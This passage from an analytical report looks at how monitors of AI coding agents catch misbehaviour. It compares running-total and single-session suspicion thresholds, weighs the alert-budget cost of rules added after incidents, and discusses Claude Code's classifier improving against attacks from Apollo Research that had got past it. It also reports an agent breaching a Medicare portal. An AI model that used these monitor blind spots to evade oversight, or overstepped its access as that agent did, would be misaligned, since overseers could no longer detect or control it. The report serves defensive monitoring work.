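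The method is worse than the ordinary threshold at catching harm that happens once. When the total is zero, a single session needs a score of 4.25 to raise an alarm, so only 40% of isolated known attacks would trigger one, compared with 82% at the ordinary threshold. A company can run both, but must then split its alert budget between them. The method also helps little if only one session in ten is bad, because the other nine keep lowering the total.

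False alarms disproportionately affect people whose legitimate work looks suspicious. If a penetration tester's sessions have a mean score of 1, the running total will raise an alarm about once every 11 sessions, compared with about once every 55 for the single-session threshold. This makes the list of approved tests from the third section even more useful with a running total.

The company also has to choose which sessions to add together. In OpenAI's July incident, a separate total for each agent would have spread the evidence over about 1,200 totals, while one total for everything that used the shared package store would have combined it. But if each session counts towards three totals, such as those for its account, tools and destination, there may be up to three times as many false alarms.

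Anthropic's Claude Code uses a much simpler version of the same idea. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. This catches an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden, but only if the classifier blocks at least some of its attempts.

### Turning incidents into rules

Once a team understands a new attack, it can update a monitor quickly. In Uber's system, new entries in the threat library are available to the second model immediately, according to Li and colleagues. But a new entry doesn't help if the first model dismisses the session, because the second model never checks it. Finding the attack can also take much longer than writing the rule, as it did when OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

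A new rule usually helps most with the attack that inspired it. *Rapid Response* (2024) used a few examples of an attack to update defences for chat models. The defences improved on new cases of the same attack and usually improved less on variants of it. This difference was largest for defences that matched text patterns or compared inputs with stored examples, and smaller for language models trained or prompted with the examples.

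Evidence from Claude Code is more encouraging. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

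Anthropic concludes that the improvement carries over to new attacks. That seems right for the sort of attacks Apollo writes, but the same testers produced both sets of attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about a wholly new kind of behaviour. Anthropic also made the change mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, rather than by adding a rule for each attack. The announcement doesn't include a false-positive rate for the new version, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more overall.

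False alarms from rules also take up reviewers' time. Suppose the company with 100,000 sessions adds one rule after each incident, and each rule raises two false alarms a day. After 25 incidents, the rules use half of its daily budget of 100 alarms. To make room, the company has to raise the threshold on its suspicion scores from 3.09 to 3.29. In the model, this lowers detection of the new behaviour from 5.6% to 3.7%. The company's results on past incidents look better over the same period, because each of those incidents now has its own rule.

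The team can limit this by retiring rules that produce only false alarms, and by asking after each incident whether a narrower permission would have prevented it. Removing a permission uses none of the alert budget unless the agent later tries to use that permission.
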